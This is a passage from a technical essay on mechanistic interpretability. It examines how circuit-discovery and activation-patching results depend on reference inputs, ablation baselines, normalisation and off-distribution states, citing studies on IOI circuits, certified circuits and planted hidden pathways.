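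Compiled transformers are poorly suited to studying these effects. In 99 of 129 programs compiled with *Tracr*, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found no measurable interaction for any component they tested. The compiler stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each step reads only the variables it needs, so the components' effects usually add up. The compiled X-Proportion program did give different circuits under different ablations, but this was because resampling had left position information in place.

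### Which claims survive a change of reference

The evidence best supports broad claims about large effects, such as that a model needs a certain few heads for arithmetic, or that neuron circuits are more specific than circuits of larger parts. The evidence for exact recovery percentages and complete lists of connections is much weaker. Rankings of heads are also unreliable when the prompts differ greatly, because changing only the direction of patching can reorder them.

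Claims that a component does nothing are especially sensitive to the choice of reference inputs. If replacing one value with another changes the output, then the output depends on that component, whatever happens with other reference inputs. But if the output stays the same, the researcher has shown only that the values tried make no difference. For example, head 5.5 would look unimportant to someone who had tested only swapped names.

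To test whether a claim depends on the reference inputs, a researcher should change only those inputs and keep the test prompts, the score, the parts to ablate and the method of combining results the same. The researcher should also redraw the prompts several times under each reference, to check that the difference between references is larger than the variation within one. For the Greater-Than circuits, a fourth search with the median and mean activations would complete the four combinations. Redrawing the prompts for all four would separate the effect of the reference from the effect of the median.

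Benchmarks are not usually set up to compare results across reference inputs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that Mueller and colleagues' benchmark pairs each input with a fixed counterfactual to keep evaluations consistent. This makes it fair to compare methods, but the scores do not measure how a method would do with different counterfactuals.

A second reference is most useful when it differs from the first in the information that the component supposedly carries. If head 5.5 helps detect a repeated name, its effect should be large when the corrupted prompt removes the repetition and smaller when the repetition remains. Swapping the names keeps the repetition, so the head's lower rank with that reference supports the claim. If the claim were only that head 5.5 is important for IOI, it would not predict this difference, and the two results would seem to conflict.

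## Whether a different circuit means a different mechanism

When the inputs change and the search returns a different circuit, the network may be computing its answers differently on the new inputs. Or it may be computing them in the same way, and the search has found another set of parts that describes the same computation.

Redundancy makes the second explanation possible. Suppose heads A and B pass on the same signal, and either is enough. A search that deletes parts one at a time can delete whichever head it tests first, because the other is still there, but it must then keep the other. A small change in the inputs could change which head the search keeps, even though the network uses both every time.

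A researcher can separate the two cases by running each circuit on the inputs used to find the other. If each works about as well as the circuit found on those inputs, the parts that differ between them are probably interchangeable.

### The same task with common and rare words

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran this test on a copying task. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and must produce the target. The researchers drew the words from four bands, grouped by how often they occur in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran the ACDC search three times per condition in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), with fresh words each time, which produced 75 circuits. The replacement activations came from prompts with random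 words from the same band in place of the repeated five, so the test and reference inputs changed together.

In the largest model, circuits overlapped by an average of only 0.366 between different bands and 0.385 within the same band, so most of the variation had nothing to do with word frequency. The gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models (0.013 to 0.032).

The repeated searches found different circuits, but the differences did not affect function. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for a band. Yet when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on another sample from the same band, its average accuracy was 99.0–101.7% of its accuracy on its own sample, depending on the model.

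They then grouped the connections by how many of the five conditions they appeared in.

| Connections kept | Share of the full circuit's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Those found in all five conditions | 14–71%, depending on the model |
| Those found in at least three | At least 99% in models above 70M parameters |
| Those found in only one | 0% |

Adding the connections found in only one band to the core found in all five improved accuracy on every band, which suggests that these connections are not specialised for the band they came from. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 point.

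Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran a check that didn't rely on the circuits, inserting the residual stream from the last position of one prompt into another. In models above 70M parameters, the output followed the inserted target at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether the prompts came from the same band or different bands.

Although the circuits share a core, they transferred unevenly between common and rare words. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits found on common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the other circuits' connections. When they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement, where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.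 This supports their account, but a common-word circuit can still be an incomplete description of how the model copies rare words.

Frequency also has a real effect on processing. The models settle on a rare word 78–90% of the way through their layers, and on a common word 61–72% of the way through. The extracted circuits show the same delay.

### Two rules that the test told apart

The transfer test is informative only if it can also detect a real difference in mechanism. To check whether it can, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determined which rule applied. One rule was to find an earlier occurrence of a query token and copy the token after it. The other was to ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the query in a memorised table.

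Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not the table rule, while ablating MLP blocks did the reverse. So before searching for any circuits, the researchers knew that the two rules used different components. In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211 and were 57.7% accurate on the other rule. Guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%.

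This shows that the test can detect a clean split in a small model built to have one. It doesn't show that the test would detect subtler competition between mechanisms in an ordinary language model. The main study also has several limits:

- It covers one family of models and varies only word frequency. The subject–verb study found similarly broad transfer but repeated only some of the analyses.
- The search keeps or drops each connection at every token position at once, so it could miss two bands using one connection at different positions.
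- It doesn't examine separate features inside a component.
- A small advantage for the band a circuit came from remained under resample ablation. It disappeared under zero ablation, but the three largest models hardly worked under zero ablation, so there was little left to compare.

### Certifying a circuit against changes to the dataset

Some of the variation between repeated searches comes from the search method. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) changed how a gradient-based search scores connections. Circuits found from different samples of the same data then overlapped at least as much as before, and often more. Another way to reduce the variation is to search many times and keep only the parts that recur.

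Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn repeated searching into a mathematical guarantee. They start with a concept dataset, a set of examples that represents the behaviour, such as photographs of crocodiles. An edit adds, removes or replaces one example. The guarantee is that no combination of up to r edits will change the decision about any certified component. With the default settings for images, the procedure is:

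1. Delete each example with a probability of 60%.
2. Run any circuit search on the remaining examples and record which components it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count the votes for each component.
4. Certify a component as part of the circuit if more than 95% of the votes favour it, and as outside if more than 95% are against it. Otherwise abstain, and leave it out of the circuit.

The procedure also allows for sampling error in the vote, and the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

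Random deletion makes the guarantee possible because it often removes the edited example. If someone adds a photograph, 60% of the runs will delete it and search exactly the data they would have searched anyway. One edit can therefore change the result in at most 40% of runs, so a vote above 95% stays above 55%. At least one of two edited examples would survive in 64% of runs (1 − 0.6²), and the vote could fall to 31%. The default settings therefore cover only one edit. In general, r is the largest whole number for which:

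(deletion probability)ʳ ≥ 1.5 − voting threshold

This calculation guarantees that a component keeps its majority, but not that it keeps a 95% vote. Suppose the search always selects a component unless one odd photograph is present. Adding that photograph lowers the vote to 60%. That is still a majority, but a researcher who repeated the whole procedure would abstain.

In GPT-2 small, certified IOI circuits were as accurate as those found by the standard search but had 58% fewer connections. In an image model, the certified neurons for digital watches responded to watch faces, while many of the neurons left out responded to hands and wrists.

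Stability under a few edits is much weaker than independence from the distribution, because a new distribution may replace every example. With larger datasets, Anani and colleagues certified stability under up to 59 edits, but by the formula this requires deleting about 99% of the examples in each run, whatever the threshold. They also tested circuits on photographs unlike those used in the search. On one such set, certified circuits scored 93% and uncertified ones 73%. This measurement is encouraging, but the guarantee doesn't cover it. A component can also be stable for the wrong reason. If every crocodile photograph shows water, a neuron that detects water may win the vote every time.

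Voting on each component separately can also discard components that carry the same signal. If the search keeps head A in half the runs and head B in the other half, neither gets enough votes, and the certified circuit loses that signal. The copying circuits show a similar effect. In the largest model, the connections found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the circuit's accuracy.

### A neuron whose meaning seemed to change

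Before most of this work on circuits, a study of BERT, a language model from 2018, showed how much a change of dataset can affect an interpretation. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that activated individual neurons most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences depended on the dataset:

- Among questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meanings of songs.
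- In passages from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date.
- In novels, they described people taking out objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie.

Bolukbasi and colleagues examined 25 neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. They attribute this partly to each dataset covering a narrow range of possible sentences. BERT also gives similar sentences similar activations, so the top sentences from one dataset tend to resemble each other whether or not the neuron detects what they share. Random directions in activation space showed patterns about as often as neurons did, which supports this explanation.

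The neuron always responded to a given sentence in the same way, and only the researchers' description of it changed. The study involved no ablation, so it doesn't show whether BERT used the neuron differently on each dataset.

### IOI prompts that the circuit doesn't explain

Studies of IOI give better evidence that the computation itself can vary with the input. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three published circuits on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts to find where the circuits' outputs differed most from the full model's. For the IOI circuit, the worst cases often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive until such an object appears.

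The reference input can also cause a circuit to fail. For the circuit that completes Python documentation, the same corrupted prompt appeared in seven of the ten worst pairs. That prompt had a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to output this word even though the clean prompt didn't contain it. The Greater-Than circuit was more reliable, and its top answer matched the full model's even in its ten worst cases.

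*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* traces one way the object affects the IOI answer. When GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name, the original circuit makes the same mistake only 14.2% of the time. Adding 63 more outputs of attention heads at particular positions raised this to 75.1%, while agreement on the prompts the model gets right fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. The added outputs carry information about the object, among other things. When the researchers replaced this information with what the heads would carry if the object were "snack", the circuit gave the right answer on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced mistakes. The original circuit's S-inhibition heads and name movers still take part in these mistakes, but they receive different signals.

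A circuit can also outperform the full model on new prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, made both names occur twice by inserting "Mary was happy" into the usual prompt, just before John gives the drink. A procedure that discards repeated names should fail here, but GPT-2 small still had a logit difference of 2.12, and the original circuit had 2.72. With a third "Mary", the model's logit difference fell to 1.23, while the circuit's was 3.17.

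The circuit succeeded because the test used mean ablation, which blocked the routes from the other words to the heads that detect repetition and left only the route from the second "John". The circuit therefore always suppressed the correct name, even though the full model had to deal with two repeated names. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on these prompts, they found all the original heads again, with 92% and 85% of the connections overlapping. A transfer test should therefore compare a circuit with the full model instead of just counting correct answers.

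Even when the heads are the same, they may be doing different things. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced which signals cause each head to attend where it does. The method uses one ordinary run of the network per prompt and no reference inputs. In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuits formed two families, depending on whether the indirect object was the first or second name. In Pythia-160M, the families followed the wording of the prompt.

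Head 9.9 belongs to both of GPT-2 small's families but receives very different signals in each. When the indirect object comes second, several earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. But the signals also differ numerically, and the choice of corrupted prompt can't explain this difference because the method doesn't use one. A transfer test that keeps or removes whole heads could miss this difference, since both circuits contain head 9.9.

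Wu and colleagues also found that circuits for individual prompts group by template. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits for two groups of templates had almost no overlap. They conclude that different templates trigger different circuits, but the copying results show that low overlap alone can't establish that the mechanisms differ.

### What the transfer test implies for the three views

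In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran the test on 136 pairs of task variants in three models. The variants changed features such as sentence structure or the number of people mentioned. A transfer counted as a failure if the circuit did worse on the new variant than the circuit found on that variant, by more than sampling noise could explain.

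| Result | Pairs | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | The two variants may share a mechanism |
| Only one transfers | 86 | One mechanism includes the other, or the two partly overlap |
| Neither transfers | 7 | The variants use different mechanisms |

Overlap was a poor predictor of whether the circuits transferred. The median overlap was 0.54 when both transferred, 0.55 when only one did and 0.45 when neither did.

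Success in both directions doesn't prove that there is one mechanism, because a circuit may contain two. Rai and colleagues showed this with addition and a task about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit had 0.12 on addition. But a circuit found on an equal mixture of the tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, and 98% of its connections were also in at least one of the separate circuits. A useful further check would be to remove the connections found for only one task and test whether the circuit still performs the other task.

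Some people hold that explanations are relative to an input distribution. If the circuits transfer in both directions, this is true only in a limited sense, because the search may list different connections for each set of inputs, but either list can explain the behaviour on both. If neither circuit transfers, the case for this view is much stronger, because "the circuit for this task" has no clear meaning until someone specifies the prompts.

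Those who think one baseline is correct also have to consider which baseline the transfer test uses. If a failure to transfer disappears with a better baseline, it was probably a measurement error, like the IOI circuit's excessive scores. If the failure persists, the task may need more than one circuit even with the right baseline. But when redundant circuits transfer both ways, a better baseline may not single out one of them, because the network has several sufficient routes.

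Internalists can accept any of these results. If both circuits transfer, they are partial descriptions of the same response function. If neither does, the response function contains two mechanisms and the conditions under which each operates. For example, the weights of the small transformers with two rules contain both the copying rule and the table, and determine which one each cue triggers.

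## Whether interventions put the network in states it never reaches

Every experiment described so far uses an altered network to explain an unaltered one. This works only if the altered network still computes its answers in the usual way. An intervention may create an off-distribution activation, an internal state that the network does not reach on its natural inputs. The network may then produce the expected answer through a mechanism it never normally uses, and the researcher will mistake that mechanism for the usual one.

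### How a replacement leaves the natural states

A mean can fall between clusters of natural values, as it fell at the centre of the ring in the earlier example. A resampled value is natural by itself but may not fit the rest of the network's state.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that such mismatches are hard to avoid. In their simplest case, the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r. One input puts the pair at the right-hand edge of the disc and another puts it at the top. A researcher patches the first neuron's value from the first input into a run on the second:

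1. The source state is centre + (r, 0).
2. The target state is centre + (0, r).
3. The patched state is centre + (r, r).

By Pythagoras's theorem, the patched state is √(r² + r²), or about 1.41r, from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. Each neuron's value occurs naturally, but no input produces both values together.

The proof shows only that some patches leave the disc. If the natural states are spread evenly over the disc, a patch between two random states leaves it a little under 10% of the time. If the natural states lie only on the rim, almost every patch leaves the rim.

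Grant and colleagues extend the result to any number of neurons. Patching always keeps the network within a set of natural states only if the set contains every combination of the values that individual neurons take, because a researcher can build any combination by patching one neuron at a time. If the set is also convex (without gaps or dents), it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. No neuron's value could then restrict another's, which is unlikely in a trained network, where neurons are usually correlated.

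They also measured the problem in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three methods:

- **Mean-difference patching** adds the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs.
- **Sparse autoencoders** replace an activation with a reconstruction built from simpler features.
- **Distributed alignment search (DAS)** learns new axes for activation space, so that some of them carry one variable of a proposed explanation, and then patches along those axes.

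With all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. An intervention can therefore work well and still create unnatural states, though this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

### What ablation does to normalisation

Ablation can also change the output even when no later component responds to the removal. Before a transformer computes its logits, it normalises the residual stream by dividing it by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains.

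Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this effect while studying self-repair, in which the rest of the network makes up for an ablated component. The backup heads in the IOI circuit are the best-known example. If only the final normalisation comes after a head, then:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

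Suppose the correct token has a logit of 20, of which the head contributes 0.5. With fixed normalisation, removing the head would lower the logit by 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, rescaling adds 0.4 and removing the head's rescaled contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.11. If S/S′ is 1.03, the two terms are 0.6 and 0.515, so the logit rises by 0.085 and the head seems to have been harmful.

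Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. It was above 1 on 90.7% of those tokens with resample ablation, 98.8% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the last layer, where only the normalisation could respond, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been raising it too. They estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they treat this figure as a rough guide because they had to cap extreme values. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed.

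Holding the normalisation fixed does not make backup behaviour disappear. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes an experiment that recorded the normalisation values from an intact run of GPT-2 small and reused them during ablation. A method for identifying the backup heads then worked slightly better, because rescaling had been obscuring the backup signal rather than creating it. The method's score rose from 0.941 to 0.983, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

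*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. The researchers disturbed the one or two neurons that mattered most for the answer, then measured how later neurons' contributions changed. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three models where they checked this. Many later neurons switched from opposing the answer to supporting it, which rescaling can't cause because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number. The 30% estimate is compatible with this result because Rushing and Nanda replaced whole heads on the tokens where those heads contributed most.

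Ahmad and colleagues also provide a scale for how far an ablation moves a neuron. They pair each statement with an opposite one, such as a true statement with a false version of it. If the neuron's activation is a on the statement and a′ on its partner, then replacing it with v gives a dose of:

dose = (2v − a − a′) ÷ (a − a′)

The dose is 1 if the activation stays the same and −1 if it takes the partner's value. If the activation is 4 and the partner's is 2, zero ablation gives a dose of −3, well past the partner's value. Mean ablation can go further when the two activations are close together. If they are 3.1 and 2.9 and the dataset mean is 2.5, the dose is −5. The largest dose Ahmad and colleagues measured under mean ablation had an absolute value of 5.1.

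The contributions of later neurons changed almost linearly between doses of −1 and 1. Of the 81 later neurons and other directions tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the signal from the disturbed neurons. They already opposed it in ordinary runs, so removing the signal removed the opposition. On this account, much of what looks like a backup switching on is a normal process that ablation makes visible. However, the study covers one task at one token position, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that other networks may contain components that become active only under ablation.

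### A decision that flips through an unused unit

A hidden pathway is a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under an intervention. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how one can mislead a researcher. It receives four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and passes them to three hidden units. Each unit applies a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero:

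- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. Their average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B, so mean-difference patching adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to a class B state to turn it into class A.

| State | h₁ to h₄ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
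|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch flips both decisions to A, so someone who looked only at the decisions would count both patches as successes. In the first case, the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. In the second, it comes from unit 1, which the network also uses for a natural class A input. The hidden units then have exactly the same values as they do for that input, although the patched state itself is unnatural.

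Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states. The decision then no longer flips, and they take this as confirmation that the original effect came from leaving the natural states. But for both patches the nearest mixture is the class A average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which has a score of 0. The check would therefore also reject the second patch, which worked through unit 1. The check fails here because the average of two natural states may not behave like either of them.

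A hidden pathway can also change the network's behaviour in ways that an experiment never reveals. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a signal that represents the context. With the first patched state, the network answers A while the signal is below 0.75 and C once it is above. With natural states, the network doesn't answer C until the signal is stronger. A researcher who tested the patch only with weak signals would think it had a single, predictable effect. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, and point out that nobody can test every context to rule it out.

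### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An unnatural state doesn't always matter. If the next layer uses only the sum of two activations, changing them from 1 and 1 to 6 and −4 doesn't affect it. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence from natural states harmless. A divergence is also harmless if later layers use only the sign of an activation and the patch preserves that sign, even if no natural input combines the new value with the other activations. Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or causes a dormant behavioural change.

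They hold that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being tested. Changing 1 and 1 to 6 and −4 doesn't affect a claim about what the layer computes from the sum, but it would invalidate a claim about how much each activation contributes, because the first contribution has gone from 1 to 6. A researcher might make such a change deliberately, to check that the layer ignores it. So no complete list of harmless divergences can hold for every claim.

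The same applies to hidden pathways. An engineer who wants to control a model's answers may only need a patch to work, so unit 3 would do as well as unit 1. But a patch that works through unit 3 isn't evidence for a claim about how the network normally recognises class A.

To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the same supposed meaning. In a small artificial task, this cut the distance between patched and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. They caution that hidden pathways may remain even when the distance is smaller. The target may also lie between clusters of natural states, because it is an average.

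*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library that automatically sorts unnatural patches. It labels a patch harmless if it has little effect on the output, and pernicious if it has a large effect. The labels are useful warnings, but a large effect may come from the genuine mechanism, and a patch with little effect may still have caused a dormant change. Nadaf calls the method a partial mitigation.

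### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers were already arguing about hidden pathways before this work. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed that a patch replacing only part of a component's activation, such as its value along one direction, can have the intended effect by activating a dormant pathway. This can happen even though the patch takes its information from a part of the activation that doesn't affect the output.

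For example, suppose a network's state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the input, but does not affect the output. The second determines the output, but is 0 on every input. A researcher patches along the diagonal direction, which mixes the two numbers equally, from the state (1, 0) into the state (−1, 0). The patch replaces the target's position along the diagonal with the source's and keeps the target's position perpendicular to it. The result is (0, 1). The second number is now 1, which no input produces, so the output changes. Patching both numbers would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged.

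*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* reports cases of this in the IOI task and in the recall of facts, and argues that they should be common in practice. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covered intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how the patches were trained and evaluated. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper. Neither side could settle how often real patches succeed for the wrong reason, because nobody knew the right mechanism in the models they studied.

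### Planting pathways to test the detectors

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by adding hidden pathways to real language models. They ran about 1.4 million interventions in total on GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The tests with added pathways covered subject–verb agreement and pronoun choice, as in "The king from Paris said that", which the model should continue with "he".

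Each planted unit monitors one direction in the input to a later MLP block. It has a threshold slightly above the highest value that any of the benchmark's prompts produce, so it is silent on all of them and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention that pushes the model past the threshold activates the unit, which then pushes towards some answer. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time, in four forms:

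- **Silent:** new units that affect the output directly.
- **Hijacking:** units that drive one existing neuron.
- **Distributed:** units that drive 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** units that drive 128 existing neurons but keep each one within its natural range, so that only the combination is unnatural.

After each intervention, the researchers switched off the planted pathways to see whether the answer changed. A wrong-mechanism success is an intervention that gives the expected answer only while the planted pathways are on.

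They first tested whether distance could identify these cases, reasoning that a patched state far from any natural one is more likely to have worked for the wrong reason. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5.

The distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, so wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let small changes alter the decision, while genuine successes often need larger ones. Distance scored higher, between 0.53 and 0.84 across both tasks, when the comparison included failed interventions, but researchers need the check most for successful ones. Mahalanobis distance, the measure in Nadaf's library, accounts for how much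 natural activations vary in each direction. Its scores for successes ranged from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on the model, task and type of pathway.

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the patch:

1. Record the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Repeat the intervention, but force every later neuron to stay within its range.
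3. Measure how much of the preference for the chosen answer disappears, and divide it by the typical preference on natural prompts.

Suppose the typical logit difference is 4. If the patched model has a logit difference of 5 and the limits reduce it to −1, the loss is 6 and the score is 6/4 = 1.5. A harmless divergence that has no effect on later neurons would score 0. In a second version of the test, the researchers first move each layer's activations towards nearby natural ones. This step may also remove unnatural combinations.

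The table gives the range of detection scores across the four models and both tasks, for successful interventions only.

| Planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural state | Limiting each neuron's range | Moving towards natural states first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Hijacking | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
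| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores in the first three rows are less impressive than they look, because those pathways push individual neurons outside their ranges, which is what the test removes. For silent pathways, the test is almost the same as switching them off. The in-range pathways are harder. On these, the second version scored 0.73 to 0.85 for both Pythia models and for agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, but it was close to guessing on pronouns in GPT-2 small (0.57) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.48).

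The experiments also show that methods which search for a successful patch tend to find hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with any of the first three types, planted pathways supplied most of the decision in 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task. The shares were lower on subject–verb agreement, from under 8% in GPT-2 small to as much as 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. When they then barred DAS from the directions that carried most of the genuine signal, it still changed the pronoun in 8–26% of attempts, mostly through the planted pathways. High interchange intervention accuracy is therefore weak evidence for a mechanism if the researcher searched for the patch that maximised it.

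A penalty for unnatural activity in later layers made ordinary DAS rely much less on the planted pathways. On the pronoun task in GPT-2 small, the share of successes that depended on those pathways fell from almost all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. Even with the penalty, the restricted search's remaining successes depended almost entirely on planted pathways.

### How often it happens in unmodified models

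Planting pathways tests what a detector can find, but not how common such pathways are. Liu and Chen therefore ran the same interventions on the original models, and added the IOI task in three of them. They counted a success as suspicious if its score was above 1, meaning that limiting the later neurons removed more than the typical natural preference. With full patching, mean-difference patching and DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any setting in GPT-2 small and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen2.5-7B.

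Even the restricted search rarely produced suspicious successes. In Pythia-6.9B, when Liu and Chen excluded the ordinary DAS direction and the one other direction along which activations varied most, the search still succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of these successes were suspicious. This is probably because the model spreads the genuine signal over many directions, so the search can still find it without those two.

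Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On subject–verb agreement, 49 of the restricted search's 154 successes were suspicious (32%), or 47 of 155 (30%) when the search excluded four directions of greatest variation instead of one. On pronouns, 12–14% were suspicious. All the suspicious cases came from patches at the last token, where full patching produced none. In these cases, the patch had pushed often-active neurons outside their usual ranges.

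Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because this model has no planted pathway to confirm that the mechanism is wrong. Limiting later neurons may also exaggerate the dependence if the layers after them respond to the limits. But the cases resemble the wrong-mechanism successes in the models with planted pathways, so the results of a restricted search in this model need checking before anyone uses them as evidence.

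The low figures elsewhere do not rule out patches that succeed through the wrong mechanism. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to known cases in the models with planted pathways, it caught 80–94% for the first three types of pathway but at most 2.6% for in-range pathways. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token and, in the two largest models, only every second later layer. Ordinary patches in these models therefore seldom rely on individual neurons outside their natural ranges, but it is still unknown how often they rely on unnatural combinations of neuron values.

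### What counts as natural

These checks for artefacts also depend on inputs, because researchers must decide which inputs are natural before they can call a state unnatural or a pathway hidden. Liu and Chen use the prompts from their own tasks, and acknowledge that a separate set of natural prompts would give a stricter test. A planted unit that is inactive on every prompt about kings and keys might respond to a legal contract or a poem.

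On IOI prompts, the backup heads seem to copy names only after an ablation, which makes them look like a hidden pathway. But Rushing and Nanda note that on more general text, these heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. Whether the pathway counts as hidden therefore depends on which text counts as natural. The same caution applies to the doses Ahmad and colleagues measured, because a value of 2.5 is far outside the range between 2.9 and 3.1, but the neuron may often take that value on other statements.

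This supports the view that explanations are relative to an input distribution. Besides the test and reference distributions, a researcher needs a set of inputs that defines which states count as natural. This set is often the test distribution, but it doesn't have to be. More interventions look unnatural when the set is narrow, but if it is broad, states that never occur on the task may count as natural.

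The result makes it harder to argue that one baseline is correct. Finding the baseline that disturbs later layers least would require natural inputs to measure the disturbance. The circle proof also covers resampling, because it applies to values taken from natural runs. Resampling keeps each component within its own natural range but can still create an unnatural combination.

Internalists can answer that a hidden pathway is a fact about the weights. In the small ReLU network, unit 3 becomes active whenever h₁ + h₂ is greater than h₃ + h₄, and this rule is part of the network whether or not any input triggers it. The weights also determine whether a given text would activate a planted unit, even if nobody has tried that text. Only the labels "hidden" and "natural" depend on which inputs are chosen. The response function includes both routes to class A and explains why the two patches worked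 differently.

The earlier difficulty with states that never occur remains. A model with planted pathways processes every benchmark prompt in the same way as the original model, so their answers to those prompts should have the same explanation, yet their response functions differ. For any single answer, an internalist can look at the run that produced it. If the planted unit's output was zero throughout, the unit contributed nothing, and no other input is needed to establish this. But a claim about how the model generally chooses a pronoun covers many runs, and these have to be specified.

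## Whether dependence on inputs makes an explanation environmental

A claim about a network can hold only for certain inputs without being partly about the network's surroundings. Comparing exact duplicates of a network separates narrow claims from wide ones. A claim is narrow if it must be true of every network with the same weights, and wide if it could be true of one such network and false of another.

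The results of ablation and patching depend on inputs in three ways, and the test gives different verdicts on them:

- **Contrast:** a researcher compares a component's actual activation with some other value.
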